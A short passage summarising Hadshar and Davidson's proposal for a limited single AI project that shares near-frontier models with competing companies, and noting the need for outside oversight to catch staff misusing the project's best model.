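A single project could have less power than people usually imagine. Hadshar and Davidson describe one that would be allowed to do only the initial training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them in competition with each other. This would reduce racing between Western developers without giving one organisation control of the whole market. But the project would still have the best model first, and its staff could secretly use it for their own purposes. Outsiders would therefore need enough access to check what the project's computers were doing and enough independence to report any misuse.
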